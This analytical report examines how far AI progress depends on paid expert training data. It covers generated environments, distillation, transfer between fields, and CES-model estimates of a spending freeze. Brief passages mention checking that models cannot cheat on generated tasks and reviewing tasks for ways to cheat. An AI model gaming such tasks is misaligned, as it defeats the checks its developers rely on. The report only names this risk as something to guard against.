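Grading is easier when the grader has information that the model lacks. Greenblatt suggested on the podcast that a laboratory could plant a subtle bug in a training program and ask a model to find it. The grader knows where the bug is, so it only has to check whether the model identified it. A laboratory can produce many such tasks without an expert solving any of them, although a planted bug may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

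Written principles can replace even more human grading, because people write them once instead of judging thousands of answers. Anthropic's constitution, for example, describes how its Claude models should behave, and Greenblatt noted that Claude itself builds training data from it. But the result depends on how Claude interprets words such as "good" and "virtue", which depends on its earlier training.

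### Tasks and environments that models make

The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have published the most detail about AI-made tasks. Moonshot's report on its 2025 model, *Kimi K2*, described both a large system for generating agent tasks and the use of reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments.

*GLM-5* (2026), from Z.ai, describes one such process. The developers collected real tasks from software engineering and other command-line work. A language model used them to draft many more, and agents turned the drafts into working environments. Another agent then revised each task against rubrics that people had written, checking that the tests matched the instructions and that a model could not cheat. This produced thousands of environments, more than 90 per cent of which could be built without errors. That figure does not measure whether the tasks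 are worth learning from.

Tasks can be generated from very little human material. *Agent World Model* (2026) started with little more than the names of 100 scenarios and generated 1,000 environments with 10,000 tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, so buying 10,000 from experts would cost between $2 million and $20 million. But the generated tasks were fairly short. A Claude model that tried them had a limit of 20 steps, whereas the bankers' jobs took an average of five hours.

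*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) applies the same idea on a much larger scale. The team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence generated about 10 trillion tokens of text for pre-training, and trained four of its six models on a collection of 22 trillion tokens. It then trained five copies of its largest model with reinforcement learning, each in a different area, such as search or office work, and merged them. On most coding and agent benchmarks, the merged model ranked first or second against four other open models. Its main weakness was expert-level science, where one would expect a shortage of expert data to show, although the model is also smaller than most of the others.

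AI-generated tasks have to be solvable, but the usual checks for this remove the hard ones. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) used a large Qwen model to rewrite mathematics problems as everyday scenarios and solve each one three times, and kept a problem only if all three answers agreed. If the model gets a type of problem right 90 per cent of the time, 73 per cent of those problems are kept with the correct answer, compared with fewer than 3 per cent if it gets them right 30 per cent of the time. The check also keeps a problem with a wrong answer if the model gives that answer all three times.

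Developers can confirm without an expert that a task has a solution. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a system in which several models make six attempts at each task, half of them with hints. An attempt with hints can confirm that a solution exists even if the models rarely find it alone. Another method is to break something that works, so that the task must have a solution. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes inserting bugs into real software, and the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that deliberately break a computer system so that another model can learn to repair it. *AutoGym* (2026) points out that many other generators write the task first and only later check whether it can be solved.

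Software has a public store of working examples that are easy to break, but most fields don't. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an effort to train a model for the semiconductor industry, where suitable data was scarce. AI turned real work scenarios that experts had reviewed into environments and tasks. The experts supplied knowledge of what the work involves, which a model could not have found on the web.

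Companies still pay for environments that people built with care. Riley reports that Mercor bought Deeptune in July 2026, after Deeptune's team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. If a model could generate 1,000 equally good environments from a list of names, Deeptune would have been worth much less. Mercor may have wanted the team as much as the software, but it plans to spend part of its new funding on more such environments.

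### Copying from stronger models

A company that is behind can avoid much of the expert labour through distillation, which means querying a stronger model and training on its answers. MiniMax reportedly did this with Claude. The answers reflect the judgment of the experts who helped train the stronger model.

How much distillation has helped particular companies is disputed. According to Forkast, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to build Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks but was far behind in mathematics and hacking. In a British and American evaluation on NIST's website, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models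 averaged 28.5 steps.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the gap in hacking. One possible reason is that American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, so their outputs would include few good examples to train on. This would be a general limit of distillation, because a model can learn only from what the stronger model produces. Refusals don't explain the gap in mathematics, because models have no reason to refuse mathematical questions.

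Copying may also become harder. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described how the company hides its models' exact reasoning and looks for coordinated attempts to extract their skills. If such measures work, labs that rely on copying will have to buy more expert data themselves.

The leading laboratory has no stronger model to copy. It can distil its own largest model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run, but it has to train the large one first, so distillation doesn't reduce what it needs to move ahead. Distillation is important to followers, but it matters less to the dispute between Patel and Greenblatt, which was about the speed of the frontier.

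### Skills that carry over between fields

Greenblatt argued that skills carry over, citing Anthropic's progress in mathematics and cybersecurity, apparently made without hiring many experts in either field. Greenblatt added on the podcast that a random sample of the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos would probably look very different from the work people give it. On this view, broad training teaches general skills, and a small amount of realistic data is enough to adapt them to real tasks.

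The two examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because both fields have automatic checks. A laboratory can train a model on mathematics without mathematicians if a program can mark the answers. That would show that automatic checks can replace experts, but it would be little evidence about fields without them.

Evidence is mixed on whether training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work at Surge in which training on office tasks that included no programming raised a model's score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5 to 26.3 per cent. But one founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks, which are easy to make, help less with other abilities than other tasks do. If the tasks that are easiest to make also help least with other abilities, a laboratory can't make up for a lack of experts just by producing more of those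 tasks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has published a rare comparison of a model trained with and without data from one field. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during post-training. The company traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot did not want to make a powerful hacking tool freely available, so it left both out of the released version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

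The company's test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts to make the software run code that the model chooses. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the version trained on the security data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 per cent, and their predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent.

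The full version therefore gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the released version, trained without the security data, gained 47.7, or 83 per cent as much. Percentage points probably understate the loss, because the last few tasks that models learn to solve on a test tend to be the hardest, and removing the data doubled the failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Measured in log-odds, a scale that gives more weight to changes near 100 per cent, the released version kept 73 per cent of the gain. On either measure, most of the improvement did not depend on security data from the new round of training.

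This supports Greenblatt better than Anthropic's examples do. Success at hacking can be checked automatically, but Moonshot did not use that check to train the released version. The improvement must therefore have come from elsewhere, most likely from general coding, which has much in common with finding flaws in code.

The result is still only weak evidence about paid experts. Moonshot removed material by subject, and much of it may have been ordinary web text or AI-made tasks. Experts may also have made some of the coding tasks it kept. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which already had a good deal of security knowledge. A laboratory that removed all its law or medicine data could lose much more, because neither subject has a neighbouring field with as much data as coding.

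### Work with no quick check

Patel replied to Greenblatt that some of the most important skills can't be checked quickly. Patel's examples included running a successful business, negotiating a trade deal and persuading Congress to pass a bill. A laboratory can't put any of these in a sealed computer environment and score the result within minutes.

Reinforcement learning makes this especially difficult because it compares many attempts at the same task. To compare 64 attempts at running a company for three months, a laboratory would need 64 similar companies and would wait three months for the scores. A simulation would be faster, and the K2-Horizon team already trains its models with simulated users. But models would then have to play the customers, rivals and officials, and the model being trained would learn from whatever they got wrong about people.

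Patel compared this to putting a brilliant new graduate in charge of negotiations with Iran, and said the graduate would not know what to do. Greenblatt answered that a quick learner with time to practise and talk to people would do quite well, since most fields are fairly shallow. Laboratories could train models in thousands of unfamiliar situations until they became good at learning on the job. Greenblatt guessed that an AI can understand a large code base in an hour about as well as a person does after a few weeks, but not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Earlier models perhaps understood it as well as a person does after a day.

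Greenblatt also said that it is hard to name a field where models have not improved a great deal since GPT-4, even where answers are difficult to check. That improvement could have come from transfer or from expert data, because laboratories were buying comparisons and rubrics in many of those fields at the same time. Patel called the disagreement an empirical question that time would settle.

Much of this may not matter for the speed of AI research, because a model can help design its successor without being able to run a company. Many research tasks can be checked quickly, for example by testing whether a change to a small model lowers its loss. Greenblatt thought decisions about the largest experiments would be the hardest to check, because a laboratory can run only a few of them. Expert judgment could therefore remain scarce for those decisions, but it would come from the laboratory's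 own researchers, not the bankers and physicians it hires through Mercor.

### Whether AI replaces experts or makes them more productive

Laboratories and their suppliers combine expert labour with model output. Handshake, for example, gave its bankers criteria that a model had drafted. Some contractors may also use models without permission. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that it is hard to make sure contractors do the work themselves and don't sell the laboratory a model's answer at an expert's price.

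Mercor's founder Foody (2026) argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Foody points out that professional work requires knowing both how to do a task and how a particular company wants it done. Mercor profits from this demand. Its figures for pay and inference imply that it still spends at least $2.60 on experts for every dollar it spends running models, unless investors are covering the cost of its AI.

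We can use the elasticity of substitution (σ) between data and compute to work out how demand for experts changes. Suppose AI lets an expert make ten times as many tasks per hour, of the same quality. If experts' time is the only cost, the price of a task falls by 90 per cent. A laboratory that initially spends 5 per cent of its budget on data and keeps its total budget fixed would then respond as follows.

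| σ | Tasks it buys | Expert hours it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 times as many | 83% fewer |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times as many | 67% fewer |
| 1 | 10 times as many | No change |
| 2 | 69 times as many | 6.9 times as many |

If compute is a poor substitute for data (a low σ), as Patel believes, cheaper tasks lead the laboratory to buy somewhat more of them but hire fewer experts. AI assistance would then relieve a shortage of experts most when that shortage would do the most harm. Foody's prediction of growing demand for experts fits better with a high σ or a fast-growing budget. At σ = 0.5, tripling the laboratory's budget would return expert hours to their original level. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew 4.3-fold in a year, so Mercor's rising sales are compatible with AI replacing much of the work in each task.

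A tenfold gain is possible only if AI can help with nearly all of the work. If AI did everything except the final fifth, in which people review the task and look for ways to cheat, a task like the bankers' would still take people more than 11 of its 57 hours, so the gain could not exceed fivefold.

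## How much a freeze on expert-data spending would slow progress

Greenblatt estimated that AI progress would be less than 25 per cent slower if each company's spending on having experts make or label individual data points stayed at about $100 million a year. The CES function can show the conditions under which that estimate would hold. Its inputs are the reduction in data, data's share of spending before the cut, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between data and compute.

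### The calculation

Suppose a laboratory would have spent $1 billion on expert data this year, and the freeze limits it to $100 million. If prices don't change, it gets a tenth as much data (D = 0.1) and the same compute (K = 1). With a 5 per cent share for data and σ = 0.5,

Y = 1 / (0.95 + 0.05/0.1) = 1 / 1.45 = 0.69

so the laboratory makes 31 per cent less progress.

A $1 billion data budget is 5 per cent of combined spending on data and research compute if the compute costs $19 billion, the most OpenAI expected to spend on training in 2026. It is 10 per cent if the compute costs $9 billion, slightly less than the rough estimate for Anthropic.

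| σ | Loss if data's share is 5% | Loss if data's share is 10% | Delay at a 5% share if output is a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 13% | 0.8 months |
| 1 | 11% | 21% | 1.3 months |
| 0.7 | 17% | 30% | 2.1 months |
| 0.5 | 31% | 47% | 4.1 months |
| 0.2 | 79% | 82% | 17 months |

The loss stays below 25 per cent if σ is above about 0.56 with a 5 per cent share, or above about 0.83 with a 10 per cent share. Greenblatt's own guess about spending implies a share of 5 to 9 per cent, which puts the threshold between 0.56 and 0.77. If the share is above 12.5 per cent, the loss stays below 25 per cent only if σ is above one, meaning that data and compute are substitutes. The central estimate of the share for 2025 was 13 per cent, so a few percentage points of uncertainty about spending matter a good deal.

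The laboratory could also put the $900 million it saves into compute. If it already spends $19 billion on compute, that buys nearly 5 per cent more. The loss then falls from 11 to 7 per cent at σ = 1, but only from 31 to 29 per cent at σ = 0.5, and the threshold falls to about 0.53.

Diminishing returns would make the loss smaller. The formula assumes that a laboratory with half of every input makes half as much progress. If progress rises with only the square root of total inputs, the loss at σ = 0.5 is 17 per cent instead of 31, and the threshold for a 5 per cent share is about 0.41.

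### Pace or level

If output measures the pace of progress, as Forethought assumes when it applies the same formula to AI research, the loss at σ = 0.5 means that a year's progress would take more than 17 months.

Output could instead be the level of effective compute that the laboratory's models reach. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats data as a direct input to AI capabilities, while researchers and experiments determine how fast algorithms improve. A 31 per cent loss then puts the laboratory behind by a fixed proportion. If its effective compute triples every year, making up the difference takes about four months (last column of the table).

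The delay would be shorter if effective compute grew faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better software reduces the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the delay at σ = 0.5 would be about two months, and across the interval it would be between one and six months.

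A four-month delay and a 25 per cent slower pace have the same effect on the first 12 months of progress, which would take 16 months either way. But 36 months of progress would take 40 months with the fixed delay and 48 at the slower pace.

Greenblatt's word "slower" fits a loss of pace, and new expert tasks do seem to add skills to those a model already has. But the slowdown may partly correct itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, so a laboratory that has found fewer of them has easier ones left. Under the paper's rough calibration, research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple each year. A permanent 31 per cent cut in effort would then slow progress at first, but growth would eventually return to its old rate, with algorithms 31 per cent less efficient than they would have been. Over several years, Greenblatt's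 estimate is therefore harder to meet if it refers to pace.

### Estimates of σ for AI research

The closest study of how frontier laboratories combine their inputs is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale examined research compute and staff. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that every company chose the cheapest mix of the two inputs. It follows that

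ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line fitted to the data.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Buyers do this when inputs are substitutes, which is why the estimate of σ is high, at 2.58.

Their other model counts frontier-sized experiments instead, assuming that researchers need to test changes at close to that size. The price of one of these experiments has risen faster than wages because the largest models have grown so quickly. The companies still shifted spending towards them, as buyers do with a complement that gets more expensive, so this model's estimate was close to zero.

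Both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent ranges, allowing for errors in the underlying data, of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 in the first model and below zero to 0.7 in the second. Even the second range includes values at which Greenblatt's estimate would hold for a 5 per cent share.

Some of the data are also guesses. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. The model with frontier-sized experiments also uses training compute as an explanatory variable, so the same series appears on both sides of its equation. The assumption also fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run, although the model is meant to measure how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year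 later, calls the findings "inconclusive".

The other commonly cited figure is 0.7. Epoch AI took it from Oberfield and Raval's work on American manufacturing and argued that, if AI research were similar, a shortage of compute would soon stop AI from accelerating its own development. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models how AI affects jobs in developing countries, cautions that Oberfield and Raval's work concerns traditional capital, not AI.

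Forethought reports that economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour range from about 0.45 to 0.87, but it considers 0.83 to 1 most likely for compute and research labour. One reason is that lower values imply an implausibly low limit on how fast progress can go. For example, if σ is 0.7 and compute and labour are equally important at the start, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times faster.

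That argument is much weaker for expert data because data starts with a small share of spending. With a 5 per cent share and σ = 0.7, unlimited compute could raise output about 1,100-fold with data held fixed. That limit is too high to be a reason to reject σ = 0.7. At σ = 0.2 the limit is about twofold, which does seem too low for a laboratory that could run unlimited experiments.

### Estimates for data and compute

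There appears to be no published estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, between expert data and compute. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, write that AI companies treat data and compute partly as complements and partly as substitutes, but that the elasticities "remain empirically undetermined". To estimate them directly, economists would need to know which datasets each company trains on, how its models perform and what it earns, but no such figures are public.

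Economists already have the right kind of formula for estimating how much a freeze would slow progress. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses a CES function of data and compute to show that, if the two are complements, extra compute is worth less in fields with little data. Its authors worried that their results might not apply to such fields, because they had studied computer vision, where data is plentiful.

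In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned computer-vision models with different amounts of data, numbers of training steps and model sizes to examine how readily these inputs replace one another. Such experiments are the right method for the question, but classifying images is very different from building a financial model of a merger. In image classification, more data mostly means more labelled pictures, while a laboratory buying expert tasks often wants to teach its models skills that were missing from their earlier training.

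The scaling experiments discussed earlier provide a rough substitute for an estimate of σ for expert data. They imply a σ of about 0.75 between model size and text in pre-training, and of 0.79 to 0.90 between tasks and attempts in reinforcement learning. If those values applied to expert data, the freeze would reduce progress by 12 to 16 per cent with a 5 per cent share, and by 23 to 28 per cent with a 10 per cent share. Greenblatt's estimate would therefore hold comfortably with the 5 per cent share, but only for some of these values of σ with the 10 per cent share.

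*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites earlier research that concluded most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as more data. That research covered pre-training on text, but if the same were true of expert tasks, better algorithms could make up for some of the missing data even when extra compute could not.

The paper also suggests a cheap way to learn about σ for compute and researchers, which is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Laboratories could ask the same question about expert data. If managers expected very little from doubling compute alone but a great deal from doubling compute and data together, their answers would suggest that the two are strong complements. An experiment that randomly gave teams different amounts of data would be more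 convincing, because the survey would only collect opinions.

### What changes in spending can reveal

Whitfill and Wu's method also suggests a test for data. When data becomes more expensive relative to compute, the change in a laboratory's spending depends on σ:

new spending ratio = old spending ratio × q^(1−σ)

where the spending ratio is data spending divided by compute spending, and *q* is the factor by which the relative price of data has risen.

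There is no public series for expert pay, so suppose that hourly rates stayed the same from 2024 to 2026 while a dollar bought 1.37 times as many operations each year. An expert's hour then became 1.88 times as expensive relative to compute. If data's share was 9 per cent in 2024, it should have reached the following level by 2026:

| σ | Expected share in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
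| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 5% |

The central estimate of the actual share is 9 per cent in both years, which alone would suggest a σ near one. But the range for 2026 is 5 to 22 per cent, which includes every value in the table, so the spending figures are too rough to distinguish strong complements from substitutes. More years of equally rough figures would not help much, because at σ = 0.5 the spending ratio would take more than four years to double even if expert pay never fell.

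The result also depends on the unit of compute, as it did for Whitfill and Wu. A single operation has become cheaper, but if the largest training runs use five times as many operations each year, each run costs about 3.6 times as much as the year before. Experts have therefore become much cheaper relative to a whole run. With this unit and σ = 0.5, data's share should have fallen from 9 per cent to less than 3 per cent. It probably didn't fall that far, so σ may be closer to one, larger models may need more tasks, or whole runs may be the wrong unit.

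AI assistance also makes it hard to estimate σ from hourly pay, because laboratories need finished tasks rather than hours of work. Suppose σ is 0.5 and an expert's hour becomes 1.88 times as expensive relative to compute over two years, as before, but each year AI doubles the number of tasks an expert can finish in an hour. The price of a task relative to compute then falls by about half, and data's share of spending falls from 9 to about 6 per cent. Someone who looked only at hourly pay would see experts becoming more expensive while their share of spending fell. They would calculate a σ of about 1.6 instead of 0.5 and wrongly conclude that compute easily replaces data.

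New training methods could have raised data's share of spending without any change in prices, because laboratories that began to rely on reinforcement learning needed environments they had not needed before. A useful test would measure the price of a finished task of constant quality and compare laboratories that use similar methods.

### Reusing old data

A laboratory that buys a tenth as many new tasks can still train on the ones it already has. Forethought notes that laboratories have accumulated a huge stock of RL environments over the years.

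To see how much this helps, suppose each task stays useful for three years and data spending had been tripling every year. The laboratory spent $111 million two years ago and $333 million last year. Without the freeze, it would have spent $1 billion this year, $3 billion next year and $9 billion the year after. The freeze holds data spending to $100 million a year, while compute spending continues to triple every year. With a 5 per cent share, the losses are as follows.

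| Year of the freeze | Usable data compared with no freeze | Loss at σ = 1 | Loss at σ = 0.7 | Loss at σ = 0.5 | Loss at σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 10% | 15% | 26% | 74% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% | 35% | 68% | 95% |

In the first year, Greenblatt's estimate holds for every σ in the table except 0.2, where it narrowly fails. By the third year it holds only if σ is above about 0.82. With a 10 per cent share, the third-year loss at σ = 0.7 would be 55 per cent. A laboratory that tried a freeze might therefore wrongly conclude from the first year's results that it was harmless.

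If every task were useful for only one year, the old stock would not reduce the first-year loss, which would return to 31 per cent at σ = 0.5. On the other hand, the formula does not account for a laboratory cutting its least useful purchases first.

### Scarce data and cheaper data

All these losses depend on the assumption that data's share of spending measures its value. If data was so scarce before the freeze that its shadow price was twice the market price, its true share was 10 per cent instead of 5. The threshold for σ in the original calculation then rises from 0.56 to about 0.83. If the shadow price was four times the market price, the share becomes 17 per cent and the threshold about 1.55, so Greenblatt's estimate would require data and compute to be substitutes.

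However, the effect depends on what was scarce before the cut. If the laboratory's researchers were too busy to check more tasks, buying 90 per cent fewer would give them more time for each one. They could fix faulty graders and reject more bad tasks, so the supply of useful data would fall by less than 90 per cent. If people with rare skills were scarce instead, the cut would have no such offsetting benefit.

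Greenblatt expects AI to keep making data cheaper to produce, in which case a fixed $100 million would buy more each year. A laboratory with no freeze would benefit too, so it would still have ten times as much data. But when data and compute are complements, that advantage matters less once both laboratories have plenty of data. In the original one-year calculation, with no old stock, a 5 per cent share and σ = 0.5, the loss from the freeze is 31 per cent. If AI doubled the number of tasks a dollar buys while compute stayed the same, the loss would fall to 19 per cent. A fivefold improvement would reduce it to 9 per cent. At σ = 1, cheaper data would not change the percentage lost.

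Compute also grows in the three-year example, so data has to become cheaper relative to compute. To keep the third-year loss below 25 per cent, the number of tasks a dollar buys, relative to the compute a dollar buys, would have to rise nearly threefold at σ = 0.7 and almost sevenfold at σ = 0.5. A threefold gain seems possible in fields where models can already draft most of a task, but a sevenfold gain is impossible for any task in which people still have to do a fifth of the work.

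## Whether data limits tighten as models pass human experts

AI can make an expert's time more productive only while the expert still has something to add. If models surpass the people who write their tasks, hiring more of them may stop helping, and laboratories will need another source of data to improve the next model. Progress could then depend on the parts of training that still need people, no matter how fast compute and AI labour grow.

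### Baumol's cost disease in a laboratory

Suppose a training task takes $900 of AI work and $100 of human review, in fixed proportions, and the AI work gets ten times cheaper every year.

| Year | AI work | Human review | Total | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 | $100 | $1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | $90 | $100 | $190 | 53% |
| 2 | $9 | $100 | $109 | 92% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $100 | $101 | 99% |

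The total cost falls by 81 per cent in the first year, 43 per cent in the second and 7 per cent in the third. After that, only faster reviewers could lower it by much.

This is Baumol's cost disease on a small scale. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that the growth of a whole economy may also depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

A rising human share need not stop growth if machines keep taking over more of the work. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and the economy grows steadily. People end up doing almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. Coey (2025) adds that innovation can change how easily one product replaces another. A laboratory might avoid the $100 review by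 finding a training method that doesn't need it.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls inputs like the human review "weak links". Computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Today's desktop computers have about 100 million times as many transistors as those of the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive.

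Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation from the journal version of the paper. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by only 19 per cent. The CES formula gives this result if AI makes half of the inputs unlimited and σ is 0.2. If σ were 0.5, GDP would double.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, looked for weak links in American history. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Better machines raised productivity mainly because businesses used them for more of the work. The estimate is preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks each industry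 had automated, a measurement they call heroic.

In their simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the idea to research. In the model, a research team splits a fixed budget between people and machines, and each does some of the tasks. Machines start with a third of spending, roughly the non-labour share of research budgets, and σ between tasks is 0.5. The table shows how much faster research could go if machines became infinitely good at every task they did.

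| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Being very good at a few tasks therefore matters much less than the range of tasks AI can do. Benjamin Jones bases the value of σ partly on a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That study compared teams with different people, so it may not describe how people and machines combine.

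In the same model, a laboratory that spends 5 per cent of its budget on experts could increase its output at most 400-fold if everything else became free. The CES example with a fixed amount of data gave a limit of only 20-fold at the same σ. The limit is higher here because the team in Benjamin Jones's model can spend the money it saves on hiring more people. With everything else free, the laboratory could afford 20 times as many expert hours, which raises the limit another 20-fold.

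A small human input limits progress much less when laboratories can buy more of it. They can hire more bankers, but they can't hire anyone who knows more than the best living experts.

### Three kinds of data and three phases

Forethought examines this problem in its September 2026 analysis of data bottlenecks. It separates three things a laboratory might lack:

- **Quantity** means more data of a kind the laboratory already has, such as more coding environments of the same difficulty.
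- **Quality** means data that shows the same skills at a higher level, such as expert solutions to harder mathematics problems.
- **Coverage** means data on skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate machines in a factory.

It also divides the future into three phases. In the first, laboratories keep scaling up until AI matches human AI researchers. In the second, a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while compute stays roughly constant. In the third, AI learns the many specialised jobs in the rest of the economy.

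Forethought's conclusion that data won't prevent an intelligence explosion is mainly about the second phase. Forethought thinks data could significantly delay the first. There is plenty of code to learn from, but far less material that shows good research taste, the judgement to choose promising ideas and experiments. If skills learned through reinforcement learning don't carry over well, a laboratory may have to record its researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of their work. This report's main question is about current progress, which falls in the first phase.

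The second phase begins at what Forethought calls AI-human parity, when a company would make as much research progress using only its AIs as using only its human researchers. Together, the AIs and researchers might do ten times as much intellectual work as the researchers alone. Forethought estimates that this would make software progress about three times as fast, because it assumes that intellectual work and compute each account for half of progress, and the square root of ten is about 3.2. That calculation sets σ to one. If σ were 0.5, progress would be only 1.8 times as fast, so weak links would matter even before any shortage of data.

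Forethought isn't worried about the quantity of data in this phase, because software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments. But some algorithms work better in larger training runs, so progress might be only half as fast if training runs stopped growing. That slowdown could prevent the explosion. Forethought counts this as a shortage of compute, though larger runs would usually need more data as well.

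### The human-quality ceiling

Better data has so far come largely from finding or recording what people already know. Filtering removes poor web pages, and projects such as Mercury collect the work of skilled professionals. Even an environment where a model must rebuild a complex program draws on the skill of its original programmers. Forethought calls the best data that could easily be obtained in these ways the "human-quality ceiling".

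Once models surpass human experts, there is no better human data left to collect, so AI has to construct it. A model could think about a problem for a long time, produce a better answer than it normally would, and then train on that answer until it can give it quickly. Repeating this process is known as iterated distillation and amplification. It uses compute that a laboratory doesn't need when it asks an expert.

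Training data can go beyond human expertise because people can already write tasks that they can't solve but can check. A model that solves one produces data no person could have written. Checking can be far easier than solving, as with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which was hard to find and quick to verify. But this method depends on solutions staying easy to check. If a model proposes a business strategy that no expert fully understands, experts may not be able to tell whether it is better than the usual one.

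Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when data surpasses the best human work, but gives a reason to think the effect is small. Data in many areas is already close to that level, and if progress there hasn't slowed, getting close can't have made much difference. This is weaker evidence about what happens above that level, where laboratories can no longer turn to better experts.

### The paradigm tax

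The other slowdown comes from gaps in coverage. Models can work with transformers because they were trained on millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to questions and pieces of code about them. When AI invents a replacement for the transformer, none of that material will exist for the new design. AI systems doing research might then match human researchers at the old methods but fall behind them at the methods AI has just invented. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

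AI could write up each discovery and add the paper to the next model's training data. But today's models don't learn a technique well from a handful of papers. They have to be trained on it in many contexts, so AI would also have to write tutorials, code and worked examples. It could, but models often learn less from AI-written text than from human text. A company could also avoid the problem by sticking to familiar methods, though it would give up some promising new ones.

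AI should eventually stop needing a large amount of writing about a new technique to learn it, once training methods let it learn from as few examples as a person needs. It might even learn the technique faster than people, because thousands of copies could practise at once and no human would have years of experience with it either.

A reader of the Forethought newsletter raised a stronger version of this problem. Good research taste has to keep up with a moving frontier, which means learning from very few examples. The reader suggested that, without more compute, AI progress might therefore be unable to accelerate until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought's answer to a similar objection is that AI can make up for weak spots with constant checking and much more thinking, and that people will keep doing the parts with little data for a while. This works only as long as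 those parts don't hold up everything else.

### Is the handicap the same at every step?

Forethought argues that neither slowdown would stop progress from accelerating. Suppose that, without data problems, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes each step take 50 per cent longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half months, so the second is still four times as fast.

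Progress still accelerates if the handicap grows from one step to the next, as long as it grows more slowly than the steps shrink. In the example, data problems would have to make the second step six times as long as it would otherwise be before it took as long as the first. But if each step would, without data problems, be only 20 per cent shorter than the one before, a handicap that grew by a quarter each time would stop the acceleration.

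Forethought also considers a model with the opposite effect. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, laboratories are already slowing down a little every year, and forecasts based on recent progress include that slowing. The slowing would end once laboratories passed the ceiling, so progress would accelerate more than forecast. Forethought leans towards the first model, because collecting existing knowledge and constructing new data seem to be different kinds of work.

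A third possibility, which fits Baumol's argument better, is that each step needs a fixed amount of human time, for example to check tasks or to see how a new model performs in real use. The delay would be the same number of months at every step rather than the same percentage. The table continues Forethought's example by making each step a quarter as long as the one before, and compares the example's handicap with a fixed delay of two months.

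| Step | No data problem | Every step 50% longer | Two months of human work added to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 0.25 months | 0.4 months | 2.3 months |
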